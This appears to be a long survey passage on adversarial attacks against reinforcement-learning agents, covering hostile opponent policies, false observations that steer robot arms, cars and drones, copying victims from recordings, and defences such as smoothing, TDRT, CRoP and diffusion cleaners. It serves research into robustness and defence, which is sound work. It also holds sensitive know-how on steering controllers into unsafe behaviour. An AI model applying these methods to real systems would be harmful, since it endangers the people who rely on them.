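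In ant sumo, the victim can often force a draw by jumping to the ground before its opponent touches it. All the trained opponents won less often in this game than the normal opponent did. Bui and colleagues explain that their own trained opponent had in effect learned to play for draws.

The table may understate the older attack's strength. Gleave and colleagues reported 86 per cent in the runner game, higher than any figure in the table for that game. In sumo, they also counted a victim that fell over untouched as beaten, which is a draw under the game's original rules. Some of the imitator's large lead in humanoid sumo may therefore come from turning draws into wins. Its lead over Guo and colleagues' attack shrinks from 37 points to 11 if draws count.

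To check that the opponent used the imitator's forecasts, Bui and colleagues blanked out everything it observed about the victim and left it only those forecasts. In humanoid sumo, the opponent with the plain imitator still won 69 per cent of rounds, while the win rate of Guo and colleagues' opponent fell from 36 per cent to 1 per cent. The penalty game gives no such evidence, because all ten figures were identical with and without blanking. Either the opponents ignored the victim in that game or the blanking had no effect.

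### When the victim's actions are hidden

The imitator in these experiments learns from the victim's actions. In a follow-up on team games, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2023), in *Mimicking To Dominate*, removed this requirement. Each player sees only the positions and condition of nearby enemies, so the imitator predicts the enemies' next states instead of their actions. The method treats the next state as if it were the enemy's action and learns a score Q for each possibility. If the players' own side takes action a, the predicted probability is

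P(s′|s,a) = exp Q(s′|s,a) / Σ exp Q(s″|s,a), summed over all possible next states s″

The players receive these predictions as extra inputs and train on the ordinary game reward. Bui and colleagues added the imitator to an algorithm called MAPPO. In battles between Protoss armies in the strategy game StarCraft, the average win rate was 63 per cent with the imitator and 34 per cent with MAPPO alone. In short football exercises, the averages were 99 and 84 per cent.

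The goal of this work is strong play in general rather than exposing a particular victim's weaknesses, but it shows that forecasts can help without access to actions. It assumes the enemies' policies stay fixed during training.

### Estimating the victim's values from recordings

In the Harvard undergraduate thesis *Efficient and Insidious Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Casper (2021) tried to reduce how much the attacker must play against the victim. The attacker has recordings of the victim's ordinary games but can play against it only rarely or at high cost. Casper assumes that the attacker also knows the victim's reward.

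The new algorithm, Black-box Adversarial Q Estimation (BAQE), uses recordings to estimate the victim's Q-values. If the estimates are low for every action, an opponent might infer that the victim is in trouble and that it is time to attack.

BAQE adapts GAIL by placing the value estimate inside the discriminator:

D = exp(f) / ( exp(f) + π̃(a|s) )

f = r(s) + γh(s,a) − h(s′,a′)

Here π̃ is the imitator's policy, and s′ and a′ are the next state and action in the recording. Training adjusts h, a neural network, until D separates the victim's actions from the imitator's as well as possible. The attacker then uses h to estimate Q. The attacker doesn't have to run the victim on new inputs, because the imitator only generates an alternative action for each recorded state.

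Casper first writes f with the two h terms in the opposite order from the algorithm, as r(s) + γh(s′,a′) − h(s,a), which matches the definition of Q but gives the wrong answer in the discriminator. Suppose that the victim shoots at goal, which is worth 0.5, and the imitator proposes a pass worth 0.2. With no discounting or immediate reward, f is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 for the shot and 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 for the pass, so the pass looks more like the victim's choice. The algorithm's version gives 0 for the shot and −0.3 for the pass, which is the right order. But it no longer follows from the definition of Q, so h may rank the victim's options correctly without measuring what they are worth.

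### How much live play remains

Casper tested the method in Google Research Football, where each agent controls a team of eleven and chooses among 19 actions. After 3 million training steps, the most likely action of BAQE's imitators matched the victim's only 36 per cent of the time in one trial and 27 per cent in the other. A simpler variant of GAIL, which also learned from the victim's rewards, reached 67 per cent in both.

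In one experiment, the opponent received the predicted action and the 19 value estimates as extra inputs while it trained against the real victim. Building the estimates required no live play, but training the opponent took 5 million steps, or about 1,670 full games, which would last almost 140 hours at the game's normal speed. The learning curves gave some sign that BAQE helped, but results varied widely and there were only two trials.

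Another experiment went further in saving live play. The opponent trained for 10 million steps against the GAIL imitator and only then met the victim. It played well from the start, so an attacker with recordings and a copy of the game might not need to practise on the victim at all. (Behzadan and Hsu had copied a victim for a similar purpose, but to interfere with it from outside the game.)

The victims were weak, however, and Casper warns that practice against any competent player might have helped as much as practice against an imitation. Opponents trained against one victim did about equally well against the other, which suggests they had learned to play better football rather than to exploit a particular policy.

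In the thesis, Casper also used imitation to disguise the opponent, rewarding it both for beating the victim and for acting like a normal player. These opponents did neither well. Casper attributes this to the measure of similarity, a KL divergence that sometimes exceeded 10²⁵. The printed algorithm also adds this divergence to the reward, which would encourage the opponent to act *less* like a normal player.

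### Doing without the game's reward

In all these attacks, imitation helps the opponent predict the victim's actions or train without the victim, but the game's reward still determines what the opponent learns to aim for. Two later attacks replace at least part of that reward, though neither uses demonstrations of the behaviour the attacker wants.

*Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Tian et al., 2025) uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write the opponent's reward function. In each round, the model proposes four candidate rewards and the attacker briefly trains an opponent with each. The model then picks the best candidate from the training results and uses it to write the next four. The process settled within four rounds. For humanoid sumo, the final reward included points for staying upright and for unbalancing the victim. The attacker does not have to write a reward by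 hand, but the choice of candidate depends on how often each opponent wins.

Another part of the opponent's reward comes from a learned copy of the victim, which predicts the victim's next action. The opponent gets a larger reward when the victim's actual action differs greatly from the prediction while its observation differs little. This bonus applies only in states where a mistake would badly hurt the victim's performance. The attacker finds these states by replacing some of the victim's actions with random ones and measuring how much worse the victim does, although the paper's threat model does not allow the attacker to change the victim's actions.

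In humanoid sumo, this attack succeeded 65 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for Guo and colleagues' method and 37 per cent for Gleave and colleagues'. The written rewards accounted for most of the gain. Across six games and driving tasks, the extra training on costly states added only 3 to 7 percentage points.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the victim's rewards are private. Their attacker controls bystanders, such as other cars on the road, and sees only at the end of an episode whether the victim completed its task. The final score R is zero if it did and large if it failed. A network M learns to divide this score among the steps by minimising

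( R − Σ M(o) )², summed over the bystanders' observations o in the episode

The bystanders then train on M's estimates. In a StarCraft battle between two groups of eight soldiers, the victim's win rate fell from 95 per cent to 8, and in a motorway task with three victim cars it fell from 100 per cent to 12. A car can also make others fail just by getting in the way, so these figures alone do not show that the attack found a weakness in the victim's policy. The attack also needs a lot of live play, about 2 million episodes for the StarCraft battle with two hostile bystanders, according to Peng and colleagues.

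An attacker who only wants the victim to fail can use an observed failure as a guide, but this would not help an attacker who wants a goalkeeper to dive left every time. That attacker could, in principle, train the opponent with a reward from a discriminator like BIA's, which would compare the goalkeeper's behaviour with demonstrations of diving left. None of these papers tests this, and an opponent's moves may give the attacker too little control over what the victim sees.

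## Defences tested against these attacks

Most defences against false observations try to keep the victim's reward high. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026), for example, measures a defence by the victim's return with and without an attacker. Return is a sensible measure if the attacker wants the victim to fail, but an attacker with another goal may leave the victim's reward unchanged or even raise it. When BIA made the simulated bodies run faster, all of them earned more of their own reward.

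The defender also doesn't know what the attacker wants. Yamabe and colleagues write the quantity that a defender would ideally minimise as

−J(π) + λ [ max over ν of J_tgt(π∘ν) − J_tgt(π) ]

Here J is the victim's expected return on its own task, J_tgt is its expected return on the attacker's task, and λ is the weight on robustness. The bracketed term is the most that any perturbation policy could gain. If the attacker only wants the victim to do badly, J_tgt is −J, which the defender can estimate. The defender would have to guess a more specific goal, such as an open window or a traffic jam, before training.

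### A bound that holds for any goal

Yamabe and colleagues avoid guessing the attacker's goal by limiting how much false observations can change the victim's actions. If the actions hardly change, the attacker gains little, whatever the goal. They make this precise in a theorem, and a slightly shorter derivation than theirs shows where the theorem's main feature comes from.

Let k_t be the change in the victim's action probabilities at step t:

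k_t = E[ KL( π(·|s) ‖ (π∘ν)(·|s) ) ], averaged over the states s that the unattacked victim reaches at step t

The environment responds to a given action in the same way with or without the attack. Any difference at step t must therefore come from the actions taken up to then, and the KL divergence between the unattacked and the attacked victim's state-action pairs at step t is at most

k₀ + k₁ + … + k_t

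To combine the steps into one figure, give step t the weight (1 − γ)γᵗ, so that all the weights add up to 1. The change at step 3 counts at step 3 and at every later step, so its total weight is (1 − γ)(γ³ + γ⁴ + …) = γ³. The same holds for every other step, which gives

K ≤ Σ γᵗ k_t

where K is the divergence between the two occupancy measures, scaled so that each adds up to 1. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then turns a small divergence into a small difference in average reward. If the attacker's reward at each step lies between 0 and R, the gain G satisfies

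G ≤ R √( 2 Σ γᵗ k_t )

The published theorem has an extra factor of 1/(1 − γ) under the root, which makes it weaker but still true.

Early changes matter more because their effects last longer. An arm that misses the handle at step 5 spends the rest of the episode in different states, while one that misses it at step 495 has only a few steps left. With γ = 0.99, the weight falls from 1 at the start to 0.37 at step 100 and 0.007 at step 500.

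The theorem holds only if G is a weighted average of the rewards, as in the proof. Elsewhere the paper defines expected return as the plain discounted sum, which is 100 times larger when γ is 0.99. The inequality can fail under that definition. Suppose the victim's first action determines whether the attacker's reward is 1 at every step or 0 at every step, and the attack raises the probability of the first outcome from 0.5 to 0.6. The discounted sum rises by 0.1 × 100 = 10, but the published formula limits the rise to about 2. The weighted average rises by only 0.1, well within the limit.

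Even with the right scaling, the bound is far too loose to certify that a victim is safe. For a single motor command with normally distributed noise, a k_t of 0.01 means a shift of 14 per cent of the noise's standard deviation. If k_t has that value at every step, the published bound allows a gain of about 14R, or 1.4R without the extra factor, although no attack can gain more than R. Yamabe and colleagues say that their defence has no certified guarantee, and they use the theorem only to decide what to penalise in training.

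### Smoothing the early steps most

Policy smoothing means training a policy so that small changes in its observation change its action little. SA-PPO, which Zhang and colleagues introduced with their 2020 model of false observations, does this equally at every step. The defence of Yamabe and colleagues, *Time-Discounted Robust Training* (TDRT), adds the weights from the theorem. It trains the victim to maximise

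J(π) − λ Σ γᵗ max KL( π(·|s_t) ‖ π(·|ŝ) ), with the maximum over all false states ŝ within the budget

Replacing γᵗ with 1 gives SA-PPO. The printed algorithm adds the penalty where it should subtract it, which would train the victim to be as easy to mislead as possible. Finding the worst false state exactly would take too long, so both methods compute an upper limit on how much the network's output can change within the budget. The defender must choose that budget without knowing the attacker's budget.

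Suppose the worst false observation moves a motor command from 0.8 to 0.5 and the command's standard deviation is 0.3. The divergence is 0.3² / (2 × 0.3²) = 0.5. With λ = 0.3, the victim's penalty is 0.15 at the start of an episode, 0.055 at step 100 and 0.001 at step 500. Late in the episode, the victim can therefore react sharply to its observations with almost no penalty, which Yamabe and colleagues expect to help it do its own task well.

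However, the weights fall so quickly because the theorem assumes that the attacker discounts later rewards. An attacker who cares equally about all 500 steps of an episode loses only half of the possible effect by waiting until step 250, but the weight at that step is 0.08. The network also does not receive the time step as an input, so training can only smooth it in the states that usually occur early. The network remains smooth in those states if the arm returns to them later.

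### Seven ways of training the same arms

Yamabe and colleagues compared TDRT with five other defences on the ten Meta-World tasks, using PPO as the learning algorithm for all of them. ATLA-PPO uses adversarial training, alternating between training an attacker to reduce the victim's reward and training the victim to withstand that attacker. PA-ATLA-PPO does the same with PA-AD as the attacker. RAD-PPO minimises regret, the difference between the victim's reward without an attack and with one. WocaR-PPO maximises an estimate of the worst-case reward and smooths the policy only in states where a wrong action would greatly reduce the reward.

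The table gives averages over the ten tasks, calculated from the paper's full results. The clean score is the victim's reward for its own task without an attack. The next column averages the highest attack reward achieved on each task by any of six attacks, including random noise and both versions of BIA. Training times are for a victim in the window-closing task.

| Training | Clean score | Strongest attack | Training time |
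|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no defence | 4,545 | 3,234 | 2.2 hours |
| ATLA-PPO | 4,543 | 2,860 | 7.8 hours |
| PA-ATLA-PPO | 4,082 | 2,501 | 8.0 hours |
| RAD-PPO | 4,312 | 2,349 | 4.9 hours |
| WocaR-PPO | 3,467 | 1,687 | 6.0 hours |
| SA-PPO | 3,510 | 765 | 3.8 hours |
| TDRT-PPO | 4,244 | 1,500 | 4.5 hours |

Adversarial training took the longest and protected the arms least. Its effect varied widely between tasks. ATLA-PPO cut the strongest attack's score from 4,268 to 534 when the attacker wanted the handle pulled up, but the score rose from 3,031 to 4,383 when the attacker wanted the tap on. Yamabe and colleagues explain that such training works only against the attack it anticipates. RAD-PPO did somewhat better, but its code was not public, so the researchers wrote their own version.

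Smoothing worked best on average, although neither smoothed victim was always safe. The attacker scored lower against SA-PPO victims than random noise did against undefended victims (972). However, SA-PPO reduced the victims' own score when not under attack by almost a quarter, while TDRT reduced it by about 7 per cent.

### Where time-discounting failed

The main result for TDRT is an average gain of 28.2 per cent in clean reward over SA-PPO. Two of the ten tasks, with gains of 96.5 and 82.5 per cent, account for nearly two thirds of that average, and the median gain is about 13 per cent. The next table gives the results for each task. The victim's task is always the opposite of the attacker's.

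| Attacker's task | Clean score, SA-PPO | Clean score, TDRT | Strongest attack, no defence | Strongest attack, SA-PPO | Strongest attack, TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close window | 4,367 | 4,412 | 4,505 | 485 | 482 |
| Open window | 4,092 | 4,383 | 566 | 272 | 254 |
| Close drawer | 2,156 | 4,237 | 4,760 | 4 | 4,860 |
| Open drawer | 4,161 | 4,802 | 1,607 | 403 | 378 |
| Turn tap off | 4,304 | 4,740 | 3,409 | 1,559 | 1,789 |
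| Turn tap on | 4,380 | 4,630 | 3,031 | 1,763 | 1,942 |
| Press handle down | 3,226 | 4,321 | 4,726 | 1,888 | 4,067 |
| Pull handle up | 4,094 | 4,468 | 4,268 | 10 | 30 |
| Lock door | 2,299 | 2,769 | 2,043 | 482 | 487 |
| Unlock door | 2,017 | 3,680 | 3,421 | 787 | 712 |

The largest gain in clean reward comes from the task where TDRT gave no protection. An attacker who wanted the drawer closed scored 4,860 against the TDRT victim, as much as a fully trained demonstrator, and only 4 against the SA-PPO victim. A score of 4,860 is possible only if the drawer was shut after at most a brief delay, so the attack must have worked in the early steps, where TDRT penalises sensitivity almost as heavily as SA-PPO does.

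Results for other values of λ suggest that protection and competence were hard to combine on this task, since no tested setting of either method produced an arm that could open the drawer well and could not be made to close it. With λ at 0.1 or less, SA-PPO victims opened the drawer well (scoring 4,129 or more), but attacks made them close it, as they did with TDRT victims. With λ at 0.2 or more, attacks scored about 4, but the victims' own scores fell to around 2,000. TDRT victims opened the drawer well at all five values tested, but attacks against them always scored at least 4,592.

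On the handle-pressing task, the paper's summary gives 1,928 as the score of the strongest attack on the TDRT victim, which is the score for the no-box version of BIA. In the full results, SA-RL scores 4,067 against the same victim, 86 per cent of the best attack's score on the undefended victim. The summary and the full results also differ on a few other tasks, but by much less.

On average, SA-RL scored 1,484 against TDRT victims and black-box BIA scored 1,002, although the two attacks were about equally strong against undefended victims. Yamabe and colleagues suggest that BIA's training may break down when a victim is hard to influence, whereas an attacker with a reward can still learn which attempts were better. On six of the ten tasks, BIA scored lower against the TDRT victim than random noise did, so its low scores are weak evidence that the defence would stop a better-trained attack.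 The paper reports success rates only for undefended victims, so it is unclear how often the attacks that scored between 1,500 and 2,000 against smoothed victims completed the task.

### Does the discounting itself help?

Yamabe and colleagues compare TDRT and SA-PPO mainly at the same λ of 0.3, but discounting also makes TDRT's total penalty smaller. With γ = 0.99, the average weight over a 500-step episode is about 0.2. SA-PPO might therefore keep more of its clean score just by using a smaller λ.

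Concentrating the penalty on the early steps seems to help, but by less than the headline figure suggests. Tests with other values of λ on the window and drawer tasks allow a rough check. They include SA-PPO with λ = 0.1 and TDRT with λ = 0.3, though SA-PPO's average penalty is still larger. When the attacker wanted the drawer open, the two victims had almost identical clean scores of about 4,800, but the strongest attack scored 823 against SA-PPO and 378 against TDRT. When the attacker wanted the window closed, it scored 987 against SA-PPO and 482 against TDRT. When the attacker wanted the window open, the attack scores were equal and TDRT had a slightly better clean score. When the attacker wanted the drawer closed, both victims failed.

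In MuJoCo, TDRT removed most of the extra reward that attackers could gain from deliberately restrained victims. BIA raised the Ant's score by 1,396 points without TDRT and 334 with it. It raised HalfCheetah's score by 1,424 and 114 points, and Hopper's by 1,793 and 171. SA-RL still added between 481 and 880 points to the scores of victims trained with TDRT.

The next table covers the fully trained bodies, which the attacker tried to make perform badly. Each pair of figures gives the victim's own reward, first without an attack and then under the most damaging one. A higher second figure means a better defence.

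| Body | No defence | SA-PPO | TDRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 4,720, 850 | 4,268, 3,318 | 4,612, 3,206 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,680, 160 | 2,963, 2,826 | 3,577, 2,981 |
| Hopper | 3,290, 820 | 3,198, 1,579 | 3,214, 1,345 |

The two defences gave similar protection, but TDRT kept more of the clean score, although its advantage on Hopper was very small. In MiniGrid, with coordinates as observations, the two had nearly the same results on both measures. Yamabe and colleagues suspect that the task is too easy to reveal a difference.

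With image observations, TDRT cut white-box PA-AD's score from 0.92 to 0.58 on the small grid and from 0.94 to 0.63 on the large one. These victims scored about 0.43 without an attack, so PA-AD could still change their behaviour considerably.

### Hardening controllers with a safety limit

Fan and colleagues tested their demonstration-guided attack on six hardened versions of the car and drone controllers, which Liu and colleagues had released. Three had undergone adversarial training against the Max-reward attack, the Max-cost attack or uniform random noise. The other three used smoothing, which at each training step penalises any difference between the policy's action probabilities in the true state and in a false state supplied by an attack. These three, called kl, klmc and klmr, each use a different attack. The names suggest that klmc uses Max-cost and klmr Max-reward.

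The table gives the safety cost per episode at a budget of 0.10, averaged over 50 episodes.

| Victim | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, Max-reward | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Adversarial training, Max-cost | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Training with random noise | 71.9 | 46.7 | 259.2 |
| Smoothing, kl | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
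| Smoothing, klmc | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Smoothing, klmr | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

Testing these victims only with random noise would have made them look much safer than they were. On CarCircle, adversarial training cut the safety cost under random noise from 48 to between 0.1 and 15, but the safety cost under the attack was still 65 to 72.

On DroneRun, all three adversarially trained victims did worse than the undefended one, but their surrogates may have been better matches. The undefended figure of 65.6 is low because the surrogate transferred badly to that victim, so the comparison does not necessarily show that adversarial training made the drone more vulnerable.

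Smoothing lowered the cost on every task. The most successful version, klmc, cut it from 96.8 to 0.8 on CarCircle. Even when the attacker had the victim's gradients, the cost was only 7.5, so a poor surrogate cannot explain most of the improvement. Fan and colleagues also found that the attacker's models fitted the defended victims about as well as the undefended ones.

On DroneRun, smoothing lowered the victim's return without an attack from 1,137 to 553, and Fan and colleagues excluded klmr because its return was close to zero. The task rewards speed, so the smoothed drones may fly further below the speed limit. Some of their apparent robustness may come from that rather than from reacting less to false observations. Each combination of task and defence also had only one trained victim, so another training run might give different results.

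Driving a little below the limit can be a useful defence. Fan and colleagues attacked CarRun controllers trained with FOCOPS, another algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning. These controllers drove more slowly than the usual victim and earned returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853, a loss of 7 to 15 per cent. They never broke a rule at attack budgets up to 0.10, even when the attacker used the controllers' own gradients. At 0.20, their safety costs were 29 to 68, compared with 257 for the usual victim.

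Such a margin might work only up to a certain attack budget. Suppose the speed limit is 1.5 and the controller holds its reported speed at 1.35. An attacker who lowers the reported speed by 0.10 makes the car settle at 1.45, still within the limit, but lowering it by 0.20 makes the car settle at 1.55, which is over the limit. This defence doesn't require a smooth policy, but it does require a rule with a measurable margin, so it would not protect a robot arm from an attacker who wants it to open a window.

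### Retraining against hostile opponents

Adversarial training may suit two-player games better, because the attacker usually wants to beat the victim, and the defender knows this and can train the victim against that goal. Bui and colleagues report that retraining victims against their imitation-based opponents made the victims substantially more resilient, including against opponents trained with other algorithms. This training would again not cover an opponent that wanted the victim to do something specific, such as dive left at every penalty.

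### Contaminating released recordings

An owner could also try to make recordings less useful to an attacker. Fan and colleagues tested this by altering the 20 recordings of each undefended victim in five ways: adding noise to the observations at one of two levels, adding noise to the actions, and replacing a quarter or half of the episodes with those of a random policy. They then retrained the attacker's models on the altered recordings and attacked the original victim at three budgets.

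With contaminated recordings, the attack on CarCircle caused 0.71 to 1.25 times as much safety cost as with clean ones. On DroneCircle, the cost fell in 14 of 15 conditions, to 0.15 to 0.70 times its level with clean recordings. On DroneRun, contamination often helped the attacker, raising the cost by a factor of 2.4 to 25 at the two smaller budgets. Because an episode's cost cannot exceed 300, the 25-fold rise must have occurred at the budget of 0.05, where the cost with clean recordings was 8.68.

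Contamination increased the errors of the attacker's surrogate and environment model, in some cases a hundredfold. But on CarCircle, the learned safety score worked better after contamination. The attack on DroneRun already had a poor surrogate, so replacing it with a differently flawed one may have helped the attack by chance.

Where contamination weakened the attack, it also made the recordings much less useful to legitimate users. On DroneCircle, a policy trained to imitate the clean recordings had a return of 740, compared with between −6 and 387 when the recordings were contaminated.

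Keeping a hardened controller's recordings secret would not be enough to protect it. Fan and colleagues attacked hardened controllers using recordings of undefended controllers, and still did more damage than random noise in 40 of 54 conditions. For three of the nine adversarially trained controllers, the undefended controller's recordings worked better than the trained controller's own at every budget.

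### Randomising the victim's actions

The defence that Behzadan and Hsu proposed against copying, Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP), has since had a partial test. In *Mitigation of Adversarial Policy Imitation via Constrained Randomization of Policy (CRoP)*, Piazza and Behzadan (2021) let the victim replace its best action, π(s), with another action a if

Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, a) < ρ

The victim takes the best action with probability δ, and otherwise picks a substitute at random. Because each substitute is less than ρ worse than the best action, the expected loss from one decision is at most (1 − δ)ρ. With δ = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1, for example, the bound is 0.01. The bound is based on estimated values, so the true loss can be larger if the estimates are wrong.

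Piazza and Behzadan used DQfD to train copies on recordings of randomised victims in CartPole, Breakout and Space Invaders. In one Space Invaders setting, the victim took a substitute action at 39 per cent of its steps. Early in training, the copies generally scored lower than those trained on ordinary recordings. But DQfD keeps learning from rewards in its own copy of the environment, so a poor start slows the theft without necessarily preventing it.

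They did not test whether false observations computed on such a copy would still fool the victim. A copy's score does not reliably predict this, because transfer depends on whether the copy's gradients resemble the victim's. The most common action in a state may also still be the best one, in which case an attacker with enough recordings could recover it by averaging them.

Nobody has tested CRoP against BIA or the attack of Fan and colleagues. BIA does not copy the victim, and its reinforcement learning can average over random actions, though it may need more runs. The closest evidence for Fan and colleagues' attack is their test with noisy actions in the recordings, one of the five inconsistent kinds of contamination. CRoP needs a list of actions with estimated values, so it would need some adaptation for a robot arm with continuous motor commands.

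### Cleaning the observations

Another type of defence leaves the policy unchanged and tries to correct false observations before the policy receives them. Researchers have used diffusion models for this. During training, a diffusion model learns to predict noise added to real data, and it can then remove noise from new data in small steps.

*Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) relies on the fact that most false states could never occur in the environment. The defender adds a little noise to the observation, runs the diffusion model for a few steps, and gets a set of realistic candidates for the true state. In *DMBP*, Yang and Xu (2024) also use the victim's previous action and its earlier cleaned observations. If the arm has just moved its gripper left, for instance, an observation that places it further right is suspicious. They clean each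 observation 50 times in parallel and average the results. Errors can build up because each estimate depends on earlier ones, so they train the model on short sequences in which it works from its own estimates. They report that the method makes agents considerably more robust to random noise and adversarial attacks.

Neither Yamabe and colleagues nor Fan and colleagues tested their attacks against a cleaner of this kind. Yamabe and colleagues describe it as complementary to smoothing, but requiring extra computation before every action. The evidence from other attacks is mixed. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* that diffusion-based defences withstand the usual attacks on images, which change each pixel slightly and rarely alter what the picture shows. Their attack uses a diffusion model to generate a realistic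 but false scene, such as a crossing without its pedestrian, and it broke every defence they tried. It uses the victim's policy and value estimates, aims to lower the victim's reward and ignores the usual limit on how much each pixel can change, so it is much less restricted than BIA.

In principle, BIA could adapt to a cleaner without any change to its method. The attacker treats the victim as part of the environment, and a cleaner in front of the policy would be part of the victim, so training would favour false observations that still have an effect after cleaning. A cleaner whose output also depends on earlier observations would make this harder, because the same false observation could have different effects at different times. Fan and colleagues' attacker never runs the victim, so its surrogate would not include the cleaner, which might well remove the attacker's false observations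 before they reach the policy.
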